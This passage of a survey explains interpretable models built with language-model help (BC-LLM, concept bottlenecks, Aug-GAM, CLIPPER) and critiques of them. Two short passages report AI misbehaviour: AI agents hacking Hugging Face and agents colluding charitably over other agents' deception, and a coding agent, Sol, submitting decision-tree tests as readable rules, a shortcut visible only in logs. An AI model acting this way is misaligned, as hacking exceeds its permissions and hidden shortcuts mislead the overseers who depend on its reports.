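4. Have the language model answer all the candidates for every document, with one query per document.
5. Pick one candidate at random, with better odds for those that predict the other half of the data well, and then accept it or go back to the dropped question.

In the simpler version with a single candidate, the probability of acceptance is

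α = min{1, p(held-out labels | new set) / p(held-out labels | old set)}

where both probabilities also use the labels from the first half to estimate the weights. To take invented numbers, suppose the log-probability of the held-out labels is −300 under the new set and −302 under the old one. The ratio is e² ≈ 7.4, so the sampler accepts. With the two figures swapped, the ratio is 0.14 and the sampler accepts about one time in seven. These occasional steps backwards let the search leave a set that no single swap would improve.

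Feng and colleagues keep the last 20 sets and average their predictions. A question that appears in 15 of the 20 sets gets a posterior share of 75%.

### Why bad suggestions need not spoil the search

This sampler would have the true posterior as its long-run distribution if the language model updated its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Language models don't, so Feng and colleagues prove the weaker result that, as the number of training cases n grows, the long-run share of time the sampler spends on the best set approaches 100%. The best set is the one whose answers give the labels the highest expected log-probability once the weights are fitted. The result holds even if the labels don't follow a logistic regression.

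The argument compares the sampler's chance of leaving the best set of questions with its chance of finding it. Suppose the best set beats every other by at least Δ in log-probability per case. The chance of accepting a worse set in its place then shrinks exponentially as the number of cases n grows. The language model's chance of suggesting the right question stays at least η regardless of n, so the chance of reaching the best set in one pass through all K positions is at least ηᴷ. Miscalibrated suggestions can slow the search, but with enough data they don't change which set it settles on.

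The proof needs several assumptions, of which these matter most:

- There is a single best set (ignoring order), and it is better than every other by a fixed margin.
- Whatever the other K−1 questions are, the language model has at least probability η of suggesting a missing member of the best set that is also the best available addition.
- The number of different questions it might suggest grows more slowly than exponentially with n.
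- The cases are independent draws from one population.
- The answers to different questions do not nearly duplicate one another.

The theorem depends heavily on the second assumption. An acceptance test can only choose among proposed questions, so if the language model never proposes one about housing, the final model can't include it. The first and last assumptions also look doubtful for real notes, where near-synonyms are common. In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, the sampler kept several versions of the smoking question. They regard this as the right behaviour because the data gave little basis for choosing between the versions, but it isn't the situation the theorem describes.

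The theorem doesn't guarantee a quick search either. With η = 0.1 and five questions, it guarantees a chance of at least one in 100,000 per pass of reaching the best set, and the experiments used five passes. The real chance is probably much higher, especially since BC-LLM begins with a greedy search that always takes the best candidate, but the evidence that five passes are enough has to come from the experiments. The proof also doesn't show that a share of 75% is well calibrated on a dataset of ordinary size.

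BC-LLM also treats the language model's answers as given. If the model often misreads notes about unemployment, BC-LLM will still favour whichever question has the most predictive answers, whatever its wording. Li and Huai (2026) work on this problem in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*. They quantify the uncertainty in each language-model label, with guarantees that don't depend on the shape of the data's distribution, and account for it when training the bottleneck.

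### BC-LLM on birds, notes and hospital records

For images, Feng and colleagues divided the 200 bird species into 37 families and trained a separate classifier for each family to tell its species apart. GPT-4o-mini wrote and answered the questions. The prompts called the label "Y" and didn't mention species, so the model couldn't rely on recalled descriptions of the species.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Interval |
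|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 68.0% | 61.4–74.7% |
| ResNet-50 with a retrained last layer (black box) | 66.4% | 61.3–71.6% |
| Concepts chosen and labelled by people | 65.8% | 59.1–72.5% |
| Questions written once from the key phrases | 64.0% | 57.3–70.7% |
| 370 preset phrases from a language model | 55.5% | 48.8–62.3% |
| Questions added one by one from misclassified examples | 53.8% | 46.3–61.4% |

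The last row is a loop in the style of Text Bottleneck Models. Feng and colleagues attribute its poor result to the small number of misclassified examples it uses in each round and its inability to revise earlier choices. The choice of language model also matters. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the loop rose to 64.0%, not far behind BC-LLM at 66.5%, while the method that writes its questions only once fell to 58.3%.

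BC-LLM's lead over the black box is small, and the intervals overlap widely. The comparison also differs from those on a shared encoder, because GPT-4o-mini supplied the concept values while the black box was a much older and smaller image network with few training pictures per family. Comparing BC-LLM with a classifier trained on GPT-4o-mini's internal representation would better test how much accuracy is lost by relying on questions.

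BC-LLM was less overconfident than the other bottlenecks on pictures of species missing from its training data. Feng and colleagues also gave the classifier for buntings, a family of small colourful birds, a picture of a dog wearing rainbow-coloured wings. The language model answered 0.5 when asked whether the image showed vibrant feathers. Its explanation, that the colours were vibrant but the wings had no feathers, would let a person reading it know to step in.

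The second experiment used real clinical notes with simulated labels, so the right questions were known. Feng and colleagues generated each label from five facts about the patient: alcohol use, smoking, recreational drug use, unemployment and retirement. With 400 training notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a model given the true questions, and it recovered more of those questions than the competing methods. The setup was favourable to BC-LLM, since a logistic regression on a few plain questions had produced the labels.

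The third is the closest to practical use. A hospital's existing model predicted readmission for heart failure patients from laboratory values and other tabular data, with an AUC of 0.60. BC-LLM added four questions about the discharge notes, which raised the AUC to 0.64. It used 1,000 patients for training and 500 for testing. Two other methods, one that writes the questions once and one that adds them one by one, each gave 0.59, and word counts gave 0.52.

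An AUC of 0.64 is still weak, and its interval of 0.58 to 0.70 includes the original score. The questions may have been more useful than the predictions. "History of drug use" had the highest share, at 76%, followed by "complex medical history" at 59%. Four clinicians rated the relevance of each feature from 1 to 3 without knowing which method had produced it. BC-LLM's questions averaged 2.5, and no other method's features averaged more than 2.1. The clinicians noted that some questions pointed to things the hospital could change, such as whether patients had follow-up appointments.

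### Concept layers inside a language model

All of these systems query a large language model for every new document. Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, point out that Text Bottleneck Models need several GPT-4 queries for each text, which is why Ludan and colleagues used only 250 samples. Their alternative, CB-LLM, builds the concepts into the classifier as a layer with one concept per unit.

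A layer like that needs concept values to train on. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) had already trained one on texts labelled for each concept, so that "food" in a restaurant review could be positive, negative or unknown. CB-LLM avoids this labelling. According to a comparison of these systems in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT writes the concepts, and a text embedding model encodes both the concepts and the texts. The approach resembles Label-free CBM, but uses a text encoder where Label-free CBM uses CLIP for images.

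It also has a similar weakness, because a review that says "the food was awful" is about food quality, so its embedding may lie close to that of "good food". A language model that answers a question about the review is less likely to confuse awful food with good food. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, which deals with hate speech and the replies to it, uses single adjectives as concepts, on the grounds that language models can rate a text against an adjective more reliably than against a free-form description.

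Sun and colleagues report that CB-LLM classifies text about as accurately as black-box language models, and sometimes more so, on datasets far larger than 250 texts. CB-LLM has since become a standard baseline. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), for example, compares its method with CB-LLM on AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic. It also criticises earlier designs for relying on a fixed list of concepts or a single concept stage near the output.

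CB-LLM also extends to models that write text. Its concept units show which concepts are present, and a developer can change a unit's value to change what the model writes. The bottleneck is looser than a classifier's because a text generator chooses each word from tens of thousands, and a short list of named concepts can hardly contain enough information for that choice. The units may show why a passage is hostile or friendly, but they are unlikely to account for each word.

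A list of concepts fixed in advance may omit something important. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) presents CT-CBM, a system designed to build a complete set of concepts, meaning one that captures everything in the text that helps to predict the label. CT-CBM repeatedly adds concepts that are both important for the prediction and identifiable in the text. BC-LLM instead fixes the number of questions beforehand, and Text Bottleneck Models stop after 30 attempts, even if something is still missing.

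CT-CBM uses a small language model to produce the concept labels, so it needs neither human labels nor answers from a large model. Bhan and colleagues report that it beats competing methods on completeness and on detecting the concepts correctly. However, a complete list of concepts may be too long for anyone to read.

### What the answers cost

The language model gives one answer per concept for each document. In Ludan and colleagues' setup, 30 candidate questions and 250 training texts require 7,500 answers, because GPT-4 has to answer a question before the system can decide whether to reject it. Testing on another 250 texts takes up to 7,500 more. Running 30 questions over 100,000 documents would take three million answers.

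Asking several questions in one query saves computation because the language model processes the document only once for all of them. Feng and colleagues rely on this when they describe BC-LLM as more efficient than methods that start from a long fixed list of questions. With five questions and five passes, BC-LLM makes 25 updates, so each training document needs 25 queries. But each query contains about ten candidate questions, so the model gives roughly 250 answers per document.

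How many queries BC-LLM saves depends on the length of the fixed list it is compared with. A developer could also ask about a fixed list in batches of ten. The 370 preset phrases from the bird experiment would then take 37 queries per image, and BC-LLM uses about a third fewer. A list of 2,000, as in LaBo's bird classifier, would take 200 queries, and BC-LLM would need only an eighth as many.

Training happens once, while prediction goes on for as long as the classifier is in use. The designs differ more there:

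| System | Work for each new document |
|---|---|
| Text Bottleneck Model | Up to 30 questions to GPT-4 |
| CHiLL | 12 or 105 questions to a locally run model, for each of up to four pieces of text |
| BC-LLM, one set | K questions, which fit in one query |
| BC-LLM, averaged over its stored sets | Every distinct question in those sets |
| CB-LLM | One pass through the trained classifier, with no questions |

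For the heart failure patients, the stored sets contained about ten distinct questions in total, so averaging over the sets would still take only one query per patient. By contrast, asking 105 questions about a report long enough to be split into four pieces would require running Flan-T5 420 times.

Ludan and colleagues suggest training a smaller model to reproduce GPT-4's answers. This requires enough documents to train on, so it is unsuitable for someone with only a handful of labelled examples. For that case, Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, design a bottleneck that predicts directly from the similarity between a text and each concept, without training a smaller model. Aug-imodels use a language model only during fitting, so they don't need one for prediction.

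The output of the cheaper concept layers is harder to check, because each unit returns only a number. GPT-4 can return the sentence about the menu along with its answer, so a reader can compare the two.

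## Models fitted with a language model's help and run without it

The text classifiers described so far all run a neural network on every new document, either GPT-4 answering questions or a smaller concept layer. Other researchers use the language model only to build the predictor, which ends up as a dictionary of numbers, a tree or a page of code. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022) call such a predictor an Aug-imodel in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*.

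The main attraction is that a person can inspect the whole predictor. With a Text Bottleneck Model, a reader can check GPT-4's answers about one review but can't work out how it will answer about the next. But with a dictionary of phrases and weights, the reader can calculate the prediction for any text by hand. The predictor also runs on an ordinary computer and doesn't change when a company updates or withdraws its language model. Singh and colleagues report that such predictors are often more than a thousand times faster or smaller than a large language model.

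Researchers sometimes keep a language model out of the final step because they don't trust its judgement. In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's researchers had AI agents help them write simple text patterns to sort messages. Kumar and colleagues point out that the same agents could have sorted the messages directly, but METR had found such agents biased, and sometimes too charitable about other agents' reasoning and deception. A person can check a text pattern for this kind of bias by reading it.

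### Adding up phrases

The oldest readable text model gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a document. To handle negation, it also needs weights for phrases such as "not good" and "not very good", but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹² three-word phrases. In Financial Phrasebank, a set of financial news sentences labelled by sentiment, 91% of the three-word phrases in the training data occur only once, so each of their weights would depend on a single sentence.

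Singh and colleagues' additive model, Aug-GAM, learns one weight for each number in an embedding instead of one for each phrase. (GAM stands for generalised additive model.) Fitting takes four steps:

1. Split each training text into words and short phrases.
2. Put each phrase through a language model on its own to get its embedding φ. Singh and colleagues use BERT, a model with about 110 million parameters.
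3. Add up the embeddings of all the phrases in the text.
4. Fit one weight vector w to these sums, with a penalty on large weights.

For a text with phrases x₁ to xₘ, the score is

s = b + w · (φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₘ)) = b + w · φ(x₁) + … + w · φ(xₘ)

The two forms are equal because multiplying w by a sum gives the same result as multiplying it by each part and then adding. Each term in the second form depends on only one phrase, so the model is additive. The dot product w · φ(x) is that phrase's coefficient. Once training ends, a program calculates all the coefficients and stores them in a dictionary, after which it no longer needs BERT.

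Here is an invented example in which embeddings have only two numbers and w = (2, 1):

| Phrase | Embedding | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| not | (−0.2, 0.1) | −0.3 |
| very | (0.1, 0.0) | +0.2 |
| not very | (−0.6, 0.2) | −1.0 |

The three embeddings add up to (−0.7, 0.3), and multiplying that by w gives −1.1. The three coefficients also add up to −1.1.

Step 2 embeds each phrase separately, so the sentence's score can be divided among its phrases. The more common method puts the whole sentence through BERT at once, so the embedding of "good" depends on whether "not" came earlier. That is more accurate, but it makes this division impossible. Aug-GAM accounts for "not very" only because the phrase has its own embedding, and it can't connect words that are further apart than its longest phrase.

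Singh and colleagues ran into this limit when they used 20 words of a spoken story at a time to predict the response of 95,556 small regions in one listener's brain. Aug-GAM did better than BERT on average. In the region it predicted best, the phrases with the largest coefficients expressed questioning or disbelief, such as "are you sure" and "wow I never". But two other regions seemed to respond only when "says" appeared with "me" or "you", and a tree predicted those better because it can require both words.

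### Phrases missing from the training data

A conventional model has no weight for a phrase absent from its training data, and usually counts it as zero. Aug-GAM can multiply the new phrase's embedding by w to get a coefficient. To test this, Singh and colleagues fitted a model on single words and pairs of words from SST2, a set of movie-review sentences, then calculated coefficients for three-word phrases. These coefficients had a rank correlation of 0.71 with people's sentiment ratings of the phrases, compared with 0.49 for a conventional model trained directly on three-word phrases.

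This requires running BERT on the new phrase. A developer who wants no neural network at prediction time has to add likely phrases to the dictionary in advance or accept that some phrases will add nothing to the prediction.

### What the dictionary costs in accuracy

The table shows the 2022 results on four datasets, as percentages of test texts classified correctly. Rotten Tomatoes and SST2 both consist of movie reviews, and Emotion consists of tweets in six classes.

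| Dataset | Conventional phrase weights | Aug-GAM, single words only | Aug-GAM | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Phrasebank | 85.0 | 86.4 | 92.8 | 98.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 75.0 | 76.8 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| SST2 | 82.8 | 81.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 |
| Emotion | 89.0 | 87.2 | 89.5 | 93.6 |

Aug-GAM gained four to eight points over conventional phrase weights on three of the datasets and almost nothing on the tweets. Most of the gain came from handling longer phrases, since BERT's embeddings of single words barely helped. BERT scored four to six points higher than Aug-GAM when it could read whole sentences. Aug-GAM also beat GPT-3 on Financial Phrasebank and Emotion, but GPT-3 was given no training examples and scored below 50% on both, so that comparison is now mostly of historical interest.

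Singh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each dataset before taking its embeddings, and embeddings from models that had not been fine-tuned did considerably worse. Much of the learning therefore happened inside a black box before they fitted w. Critics dispute whether coefficients taken from an opaque model count as explained.

The dictionary is also too long to read in full. Financial Phrasebank alone has 39,597 distinct three-word phrases, each with its own coefficient. A reader can still check a single prediction, because a 20-word sentence contains at most 57 phrases of up to three words. A reader can also sort the dictionary and look at its largest entries. Many of the small entries seem unnecessary, since deleting half the coefficients improved test accuracy on Financial Phrasebank and Emotion when the model used phrases of up to four words.

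If the loss of accuracy is too large, a developer could use both models. When Singh and colleagues used Aug-GAM for the half of the texts on which it was most confident and BERT for the rest, accuracy fell by only about half a point on average.

### Trees with lists of synonyms

Singh and colleagues' other method, Aug-Tree, needs only text output from a language model. An ordinary decision tree might test whether a review contains the phrase "not good" and then need further tests for "bad", "poor" and "dull". Aug-Tree starts from the phrase that best separates the labels, prompts GPT-3 for 100 similar phrases, and tries adding each to the test. It discards any that leave the labels more mixed. A single test then checks whether the review contains any of the phrases that remain.

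In one fitted set of trees, the list for "fell" included "slipped", "slumped", "plunged" and "lost ground". Three doctoral students rated how well such lists matched the original phrase, and their ratings averaged between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5 on the four datasets. Randomly paired lists averaged 1.3. These trees were less accurate than the additive models but more accurate than ordinary trees, sometimes by a small margin, as on the financial news, and sometimes by a fairly large one, as on the tweets. A developer who disagrees with an entry can delete it from the list, which is easier than working out which of 40,000 coefficients to change.

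### Language models that read fitted curves

Ordinary software already fits good additive models to tables, and a language model can be more useful afterwards, for checking them. An expert needs a long time to check a model with dozens of curves, and some of the curves will be misleading. *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, 2023) explains why curves mislead in medicine. Patients who appear to be at low risk in hospital records may be the ones who received effective treatment. A hospital that used a model fitted to these records to decide whom to treat could withhold the treatment that had kept those patients alive.

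In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) use the running example of an explainable boosting machine that predicts death from pneumonia. Each of the model's curves is a series of flat steps, so a list of intervals and values describes it exactly. The age curve, for example, contributes −0.467 to the log-odds of death from age 18 to 50.5, and 0.503 from 88.5 to 106. GPT-4 received the curves one at a time, summarized each, and then combined the summaries into a description of the whole model. The full model was about 43,600 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), more than GPT-4 could then take in at once, while the longest curve was about 2,300.

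Bordt and colleagues also measured how well this works, using 31 curves from six datasets. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of the 31 curves. It recognised 11 of 12 curves that only rose or only fell, but wrongly put 9 of 50 others in that category, most of which nearly fit it. The older GPT-3.5 read 3 of the 75 values correctly.

Bordt and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the curve for creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and asked whether anything in it was surprising. GPT-4 pointed out that the predicted risk of death fell once creatinine passed about 5, and again after about 10.4. It suggested that this might be because few patients had such high values, or because those patients had received more aggressive care. A clinician rated the answer accurate and potentially useful. Lengerich and colleagues propose having the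 language model also suggest a repair, such as correcting the data or changing the model.

One of the exchanges that Lengerich and colleagues present as a success seems to contain a mistake. They asked GPT-4 for the average risk of an 82-year-old patient. It found the right step in the age curve, 0.29, put it through the logistic function and answered 57.2%, which they call correct. But 0.29 is only the contribution of age. The additive model also adds a constant and the contributions of every other feature before it converts the score to a probability. If the constant were −2 (an invented figure) and the other features contributed nothing, the risk would be about 15%. The 0.29 means that the odds of death are about 1.34 times those of an otherwise identical patient whose age contributes zero. A clinician who trusted the 57.2% would be badly misled, even though the curve itself was easy to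 read.

A language model might also describe a subject from its training data and overlook the curve. Bordt and colleagues tested this by altering fitted models. When they swapped the values for men and women in a model of Titanic passengers, GPT-4 correctly reported that the model now predicted higher survival for men, and called this counterintuitive. When they turned every curve in a model of iris flowers upside down, GPT-4's description changed to match. They call the evidence "far from conclusive" and say that experts have to verify whatever the language model reports.

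They also saw no clear way to give a language model the same access to a black box. The language model in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) lacked that access and could only send invented patients to a clinical model and look at the predictions. It still found planted flaws in 96% of blinded runs, and a script written for the purpose did as well. It also described the models more faithfully than an analyst's additive imitation did, but used a median of 128 terms to the analyst's 42. A language model can therefore find many flaws without readable curves, though a curve still helps a person check its claims.

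### Hints about which columns matter

Language models can also influence the fit itself. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) describes a method called LLM-Lasso, in which a language model estimates each column's likely importance from a description of it. These estimates then help determine which columns a sparse linear model keeps, and the finished model is still a short weighted sum.

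This approach is meant for small datasets, which may contain too few cases to show which columns matter. But having few cases also makes it hard to tell how far to trust the language model's hints. LLM-Lasso sets the level of trust by testing on held-out parts of the training data, and the results vary so much that the fit can depend too heavily on the language model. The 2026 paper instead turns each estimate into a prior probability that the column belongs in the model, which strong evidence in the data can override. In simulations, this method still performed well when the hints were misleading and clearly outperformed the alternatives when the hints were accurate.

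Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) use foundation models to choose which pairs of columns an additive model treats jointly. A good choice could eliminate most of the pair plots that make such models too long to read.

### One rule per round

Early researchers who used language models to write rules for tabular data tended to ask for many. In most of its published experiments, FeatLLM (Han, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) generates 200 rules for each class from at most 64 training examples, and another algorithm learns how to combine them. Each rule is readable, but a two-class model has 400 of them. The basic version of CLIPPER, a system built by Kumar and colleagues, averages 9.6 rules, even with 2,000 training examples.

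CLIPPER is a modified version of SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999. Both use boosting, a procedure that adds one rule at a time and gives more weight to the training cases that the existing rules handle badly. The case weights always add up to 1. Each round of CLIPPER goes as follows:

1. The program draws up to 100 training cases, with better odds for those that have more weight.
2. A small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, receives these cases with their labels and column names. It writes one rule as a short Python function, which might test whether a person is over 40 and has a degree.
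3. The program applies the rule to all the training cases. It adds up the weights of the positive cases that match (p) and of the negative cases that match (q).
4. The program decides whether to keep the rule, calculates its weight in the final score, and updates the case weights.

SLIPPER differs only in step 2, where it searches through combinations of simple conditions and uses no language model.

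With n training cases, the rule's weight is

α = ½ · ln((p + ε) / (q + ε)), where ε = 1/(2n)

The small number ε prevents division by zero when a rule matches no negative cases. Suppose a rule matches positive cases with a total weight of 0.30 and negative cases with a total weight of 0.05, and n is 1,200. Then ε is about 0.0004, the ratio is about 5.96, and α is about 0.89. The model adds 0.89 to the score of any new case that matches the rule. If p and q were equal, α would be 0, because matching the rule would give no information about the label.

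The program keeps a rule only if √p − √q is larger than it would be for a rule that gives every case the same answer. In this example, √0.30 − √0.05 is about 0.32. When the two classes have equal total weight, that threshold is 0, so the program keeps the rule.

The program then multiplies the weight of each matching positive case by e^−0.89 ≈ 0.41 and of each matching negative case by e^0.89 ≈ 2.44. The weights in each group now add up to about 0.12. The rule therefore does no better than chance on the reweighted data, so the next rule has to pick up a different pattern. The program then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

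### CLIPPER on tables

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on public datasets on topics such as income, re-arrest, loan repayment and lost customers. The table gives the average error on seven of them over ten runs each, with 1,200 training cases.

| Method | Information used to write each rule | Error |
|---|---|---|
| SLIPPER | 100 sampled cases | 23.4% |
| CLIPPER | 100 sampled cases | 22.5% |
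| SLIPPER | All training cases | 22.0% |
| CLIPPER with hints | 100 sampled cases, plus the best single condition for each column | 21.7% |
| RuleFit | All training cases | 21.8% |
| Boosted stumps | All training cases | 21.7% |

When each was given 100 cases, the language model wrote better rules than the search did at all nine training sizes. But ordinary software can search all 1,200 cases with little computation, which a language model can't do. Giving the language model more cases didn't help on a separate group of datasets, where error rose slightly, from 20.5% to 20.9%, as the sample grew from 100 to 400. Without hints, CLIPPER outperformed the full search only up to about 500 training cases.

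The hints come from SLIPPER's search through all the data, so the version of CLIPPER that uses them combines both methods. This version had a lower error than the full search at eight of nine training sizes. At the largest, 2,000 cases, the full search had an error of 21.3% and CLIPPER 21.6%. The trend suggests that a language model's general knowledge helps less as the training data grow.

The last two rows of the table show two quite readable methods that don't use a language model and did about as well as CLIPPER with hints. RuleFit combines up to 30 rules with linear terms, and the boosted stumps are a sum of 15 tests that each involve one column. On the stroke dataset, several methods had an error of 4.9% in every run, probably because they never predicted a stroke, so low error there doesn't show that a method has found useful rules.

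CLIPPER's advantage seems to come from knowing what the columns mean. Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of all datasets, columns, categories and classes with meaningless codes such as "a01", and left the data otherwise unchanged. With 250 training cases, CLIPPER's average error on eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. SLIPPER, which searched all 250 cases, had an average error of 23.1%, so CLIPPER had no advantage without the names.

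These datasets have been public for years, however, and the language model may have been trained on text about them. Removing the names keeps the model from using general knowledge, such as the link between education and income, but it also removes any cue to recall that particular dataset, so the test can't separate the two effects.

### CLIPPER on text

Language models helped much more with text. The table gives the average error on five datasets, two of spam and three of sentences from reviews.

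| Method | 50 training texts | 750 training texts |
|---|---|---|
| SLIPPER, testing for words | 34.2% | 26.0% |
| HS-Tree, a small decision tree on word weights | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| CLIPPER, testing for words | 29.3% | 16.4% |
| CLIPPER, free to use text patterns | 28.2% | 14.8% |

With 750 texts, CLIPPER cut SLIPPER's error by almost ten points when both could only test whether certain words were present. Adding text patterns, which can match word order and numbers, lowered CLIPPER's error by another 1.6 points. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing better words, probably because a language model that reads several complaints containing "awful" can add "dreadful" to the rule without seeing an example that contains it.

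On the three sets of review sentences, between 19% and 25% of the predictions were still wrong. On YouTube spam, HS-Tree did better than CLIPPER with 750 texts (6.6% error against 8.3%).

To check for memorised data, Kumar and colleagues used 1,138 abstracts of economics papers whose labels appeared only after the language model's training ended. The abstracts were older, so the model may have read them, but without those labels. CLIPPER with text patterns had the lowest error at every training size, and at the largest size its error was 6.9%, against SLIPPER's 8.4%. When CLIPPER could only test for words, its error at that size was 9.0%, slightly worse than SLIPPER's.

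RuleChef also has a language model write rules from examples, but it starts with a small set and then revises it. When both systems used the same language model and 200 training questions to sort bank customers' questions into five types, CLIPPER had an error rate of 8.0% and RuleChef 39.7%. RuleChef usually replaced its first rules with one broad pattern for each type, and about half of the questions matched none of these patterns. The gap may be narrower with a stronger language model, which RuleChef's developers used.

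The hardest text task was to predict which of 55 medical calculators a patient's note called for. CLIPPER led with 220 and 870 training notes. With 3,302, SLIPPER, which searches all the data but could only test for words, again did better. It was right 30.9% of the time, compared with 28.5% for CLIPPER, and neither figure would be good enough for a hospital.

CLIPPER did much better at extracting values from notes, such as a patient's age, weight or sodium level. One of its patterns, for example, extracts the number before "-year-old". Its Python rules found 91.4% of the requested values, and 96.1% of the values they returned were correct. A set of patterns that the researchers built with a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, found 93.7%, with 97.0% correct. A developer could feed the extracted numbers into a readable predictor, such as an additive model or a scoring system, without running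 a neural network on any note.

### Readable rules and where they came from

CLIPPER's accuracy depends more on its step-by-step procedure than on the strength of its language model. With 1,200 training cases, the error was 24.8% when Kumar and colleagues asked for a complete classifier at once, and 22.4% when the same model wrote one rule at a time. Results varied by no more than 1.5 points across language models, including one small enough to run locally. A full training run with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite costs about four cents.

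Kumar and colleagues also gave the whole task to general-purpose coding agents, which can run their own programs on the data. The best was Sol, an OpenAI model, which averaged an error of 20.7% with 250 training cases, compared with CLIPPER's 23.5%. According to the logs, Sol had downloaded standard machine-learning software in 10 of its 24 runs. In one case it had fitted a decision tree and copied the tree's tests out as if-then rules. The researchers had asked for readable rules but had not forbidden this. When they did, Sol's error rose to 22.9%, close to CLIPPER's.

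The rules Sol submitted looked like any others, and a reader could learn how it had found them only from the logs. Sol's shortcut of downloading software may be acceptable to an analyst who just wants a short and accurate set of rules, although three other agents that downloaded the same software did worse than the best competing system in those runs.

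## The objection that the opacity has moved into the features

When VLG-CBM identified a photograph as a bobolink, the phrase "black V on the back" contributed 4.30 points to the total score of 6.62. A reader can check the multiplication that produced the 4.30 and the sum that produced the total. But the only explanation for the photograph's high score on the phrase is a weighted sum of 512 unnamed numbers, which is no better than the explanation a linear probe gives. Critics conclude that a concept bottleneck only postpones the opaque step.

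In the notation f(g(x)), reading the head f shows how the prediction follows from the concept values g(x). But reading f explains why a particular input got its prediction only to the extent that the reader understands those values.

The standard behind this objection appears in Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Heavily engineered or anonymous inputs fail that test, however simple the formula. Lipton adds that linear models often need such inputs to match deep networks, so their inputs can be hard to understand even when the formula is clear. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies the same standard to additive models and counts them as decomposable because a person can study each curve separately. That works for an input such as age. A concept value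 also has a name, but the name helps only if the value measures the concept it describes.

### Choice, values and weights

A reader might want to know why the model uses these concepts, why this input got these values, or why the head gives the concepts these weights. The methods differ in which of the concepts, values and weights a neural network determines.

| Method | Choice of concepts | Values for a new input | Weights or tests in the head |
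|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo, Label-free CBM, VLG-CBM | Partly opaque: GPT-3 proposes, known rules select | Opaque | Known procedure, opaque values |
| Text Bottleneck Models, BC-LLM | Partly opaque: a language model proposes, tests on data select | Opaque, sometimes with a quotation or reason | Known procedure, opaque values |
| CHiLL | Open: people wrote the questions | Opaque | Known procedure, opaque values |
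| Aug-GAM | Open: all phrases up to a set length | Open: a program looks for the phrase | Opaque: computed from BERT's embeddings |
| Aug-Tree | Partly opaque: GPT-3 suggests similar phrases | Open | Open |
| CLIPPER | Partly opaque: a language model writes the rules | Open: a program runs them | Open: a formula sets each weight |

Aug-GAM is unusual in that a reader can look up the coefficient of "not very" and disagree with it, but can't trace it back to particular training sentences, because it comes from BERT's embedding of the phrase.

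An opaque weight is less of a problem than an opaque concept value. The dictionary of weights is fixed before use, so an analyst can inspect and correct its largest entries and know that they will stay the same for the next document. A neural network that supplies concept values computes new ones for every input, so checking its past values doesn't establish that the next ones will be right. The objection therefore applies most strongly to LaBo and much less to CLIPPER, even though a language model wrote CLIPPER's rules.

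The choice of concepts can mislead a reader even when every value is correct. In Lipton's example of a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include old age. Old people are more likely to get vaccinated and may also be at higher risk, so the vaccine can appear harmful if the model omits age.

In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) try to detect such gaps. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes places by their distance from the North and South Poles. Moving along the surface towards one pole means moving away from the other, but a diver gets closer to both, which makes no sense without the concept of depth. Their method looks for an unnamed feature in a foundation model's embeddings that contradicts the relation between two named concepts in this way. In 50 simulations,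 it gave higher scores for a round Earth than for a flat one, but only when they measured similarity by its effect on the prediction. A developer could use such a score to detect that a concept is missing, though someone would still have to work out what it is.

### How a value can carry more than its name

Koh and colleagues wrote that the prediction relies on the input "entirely through the bottleneck". That is true of the model's architecture, but a single number in the bottleneck can carry a lot of information.

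*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) gave one of the first demonstrations. The researchers rebuilt the knee x-ray model with only one of its ten concepts at a time. A predictor given the true value of that concept had a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. When the researchers trained the extractor and head together, the one-concept models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a jointly trained model with all ten. The single number that the extractor passed to the head must have held information about the arthritis grade that the concept itself doesn't.

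Margeloiu and colleagues also used standard methods for highlighting the pixels that influence a value. In the bird images, the value for "leg color" did not depend mainly on the leg, and the value for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird. They caution that the highlighting methods may be unsuitable for this, and the x-ray errors are stronger evidence.

When they trained the two parts separately, the one-concept models did about as well as the predictor with the true value, which suggested that separate training would solve the problem. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that it doesn't always work. They trained a network to recognise handwritten fours and fives, then used only its two scores to predict whether other digits were odd or even. Since none of these digits was a four or a five, the true answers for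 both concepts were always "no", and a predictor that used them could only guess. A predictor that used the network's scores was 69% accurate.

A score for "is this a four?" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits. A nine may lie closer than a zero, so the score can help tell them apart even though neither is a four. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) offers the simpler explanation that computing the scores projects the data onto a few directions, which keeps some of the data's structure.

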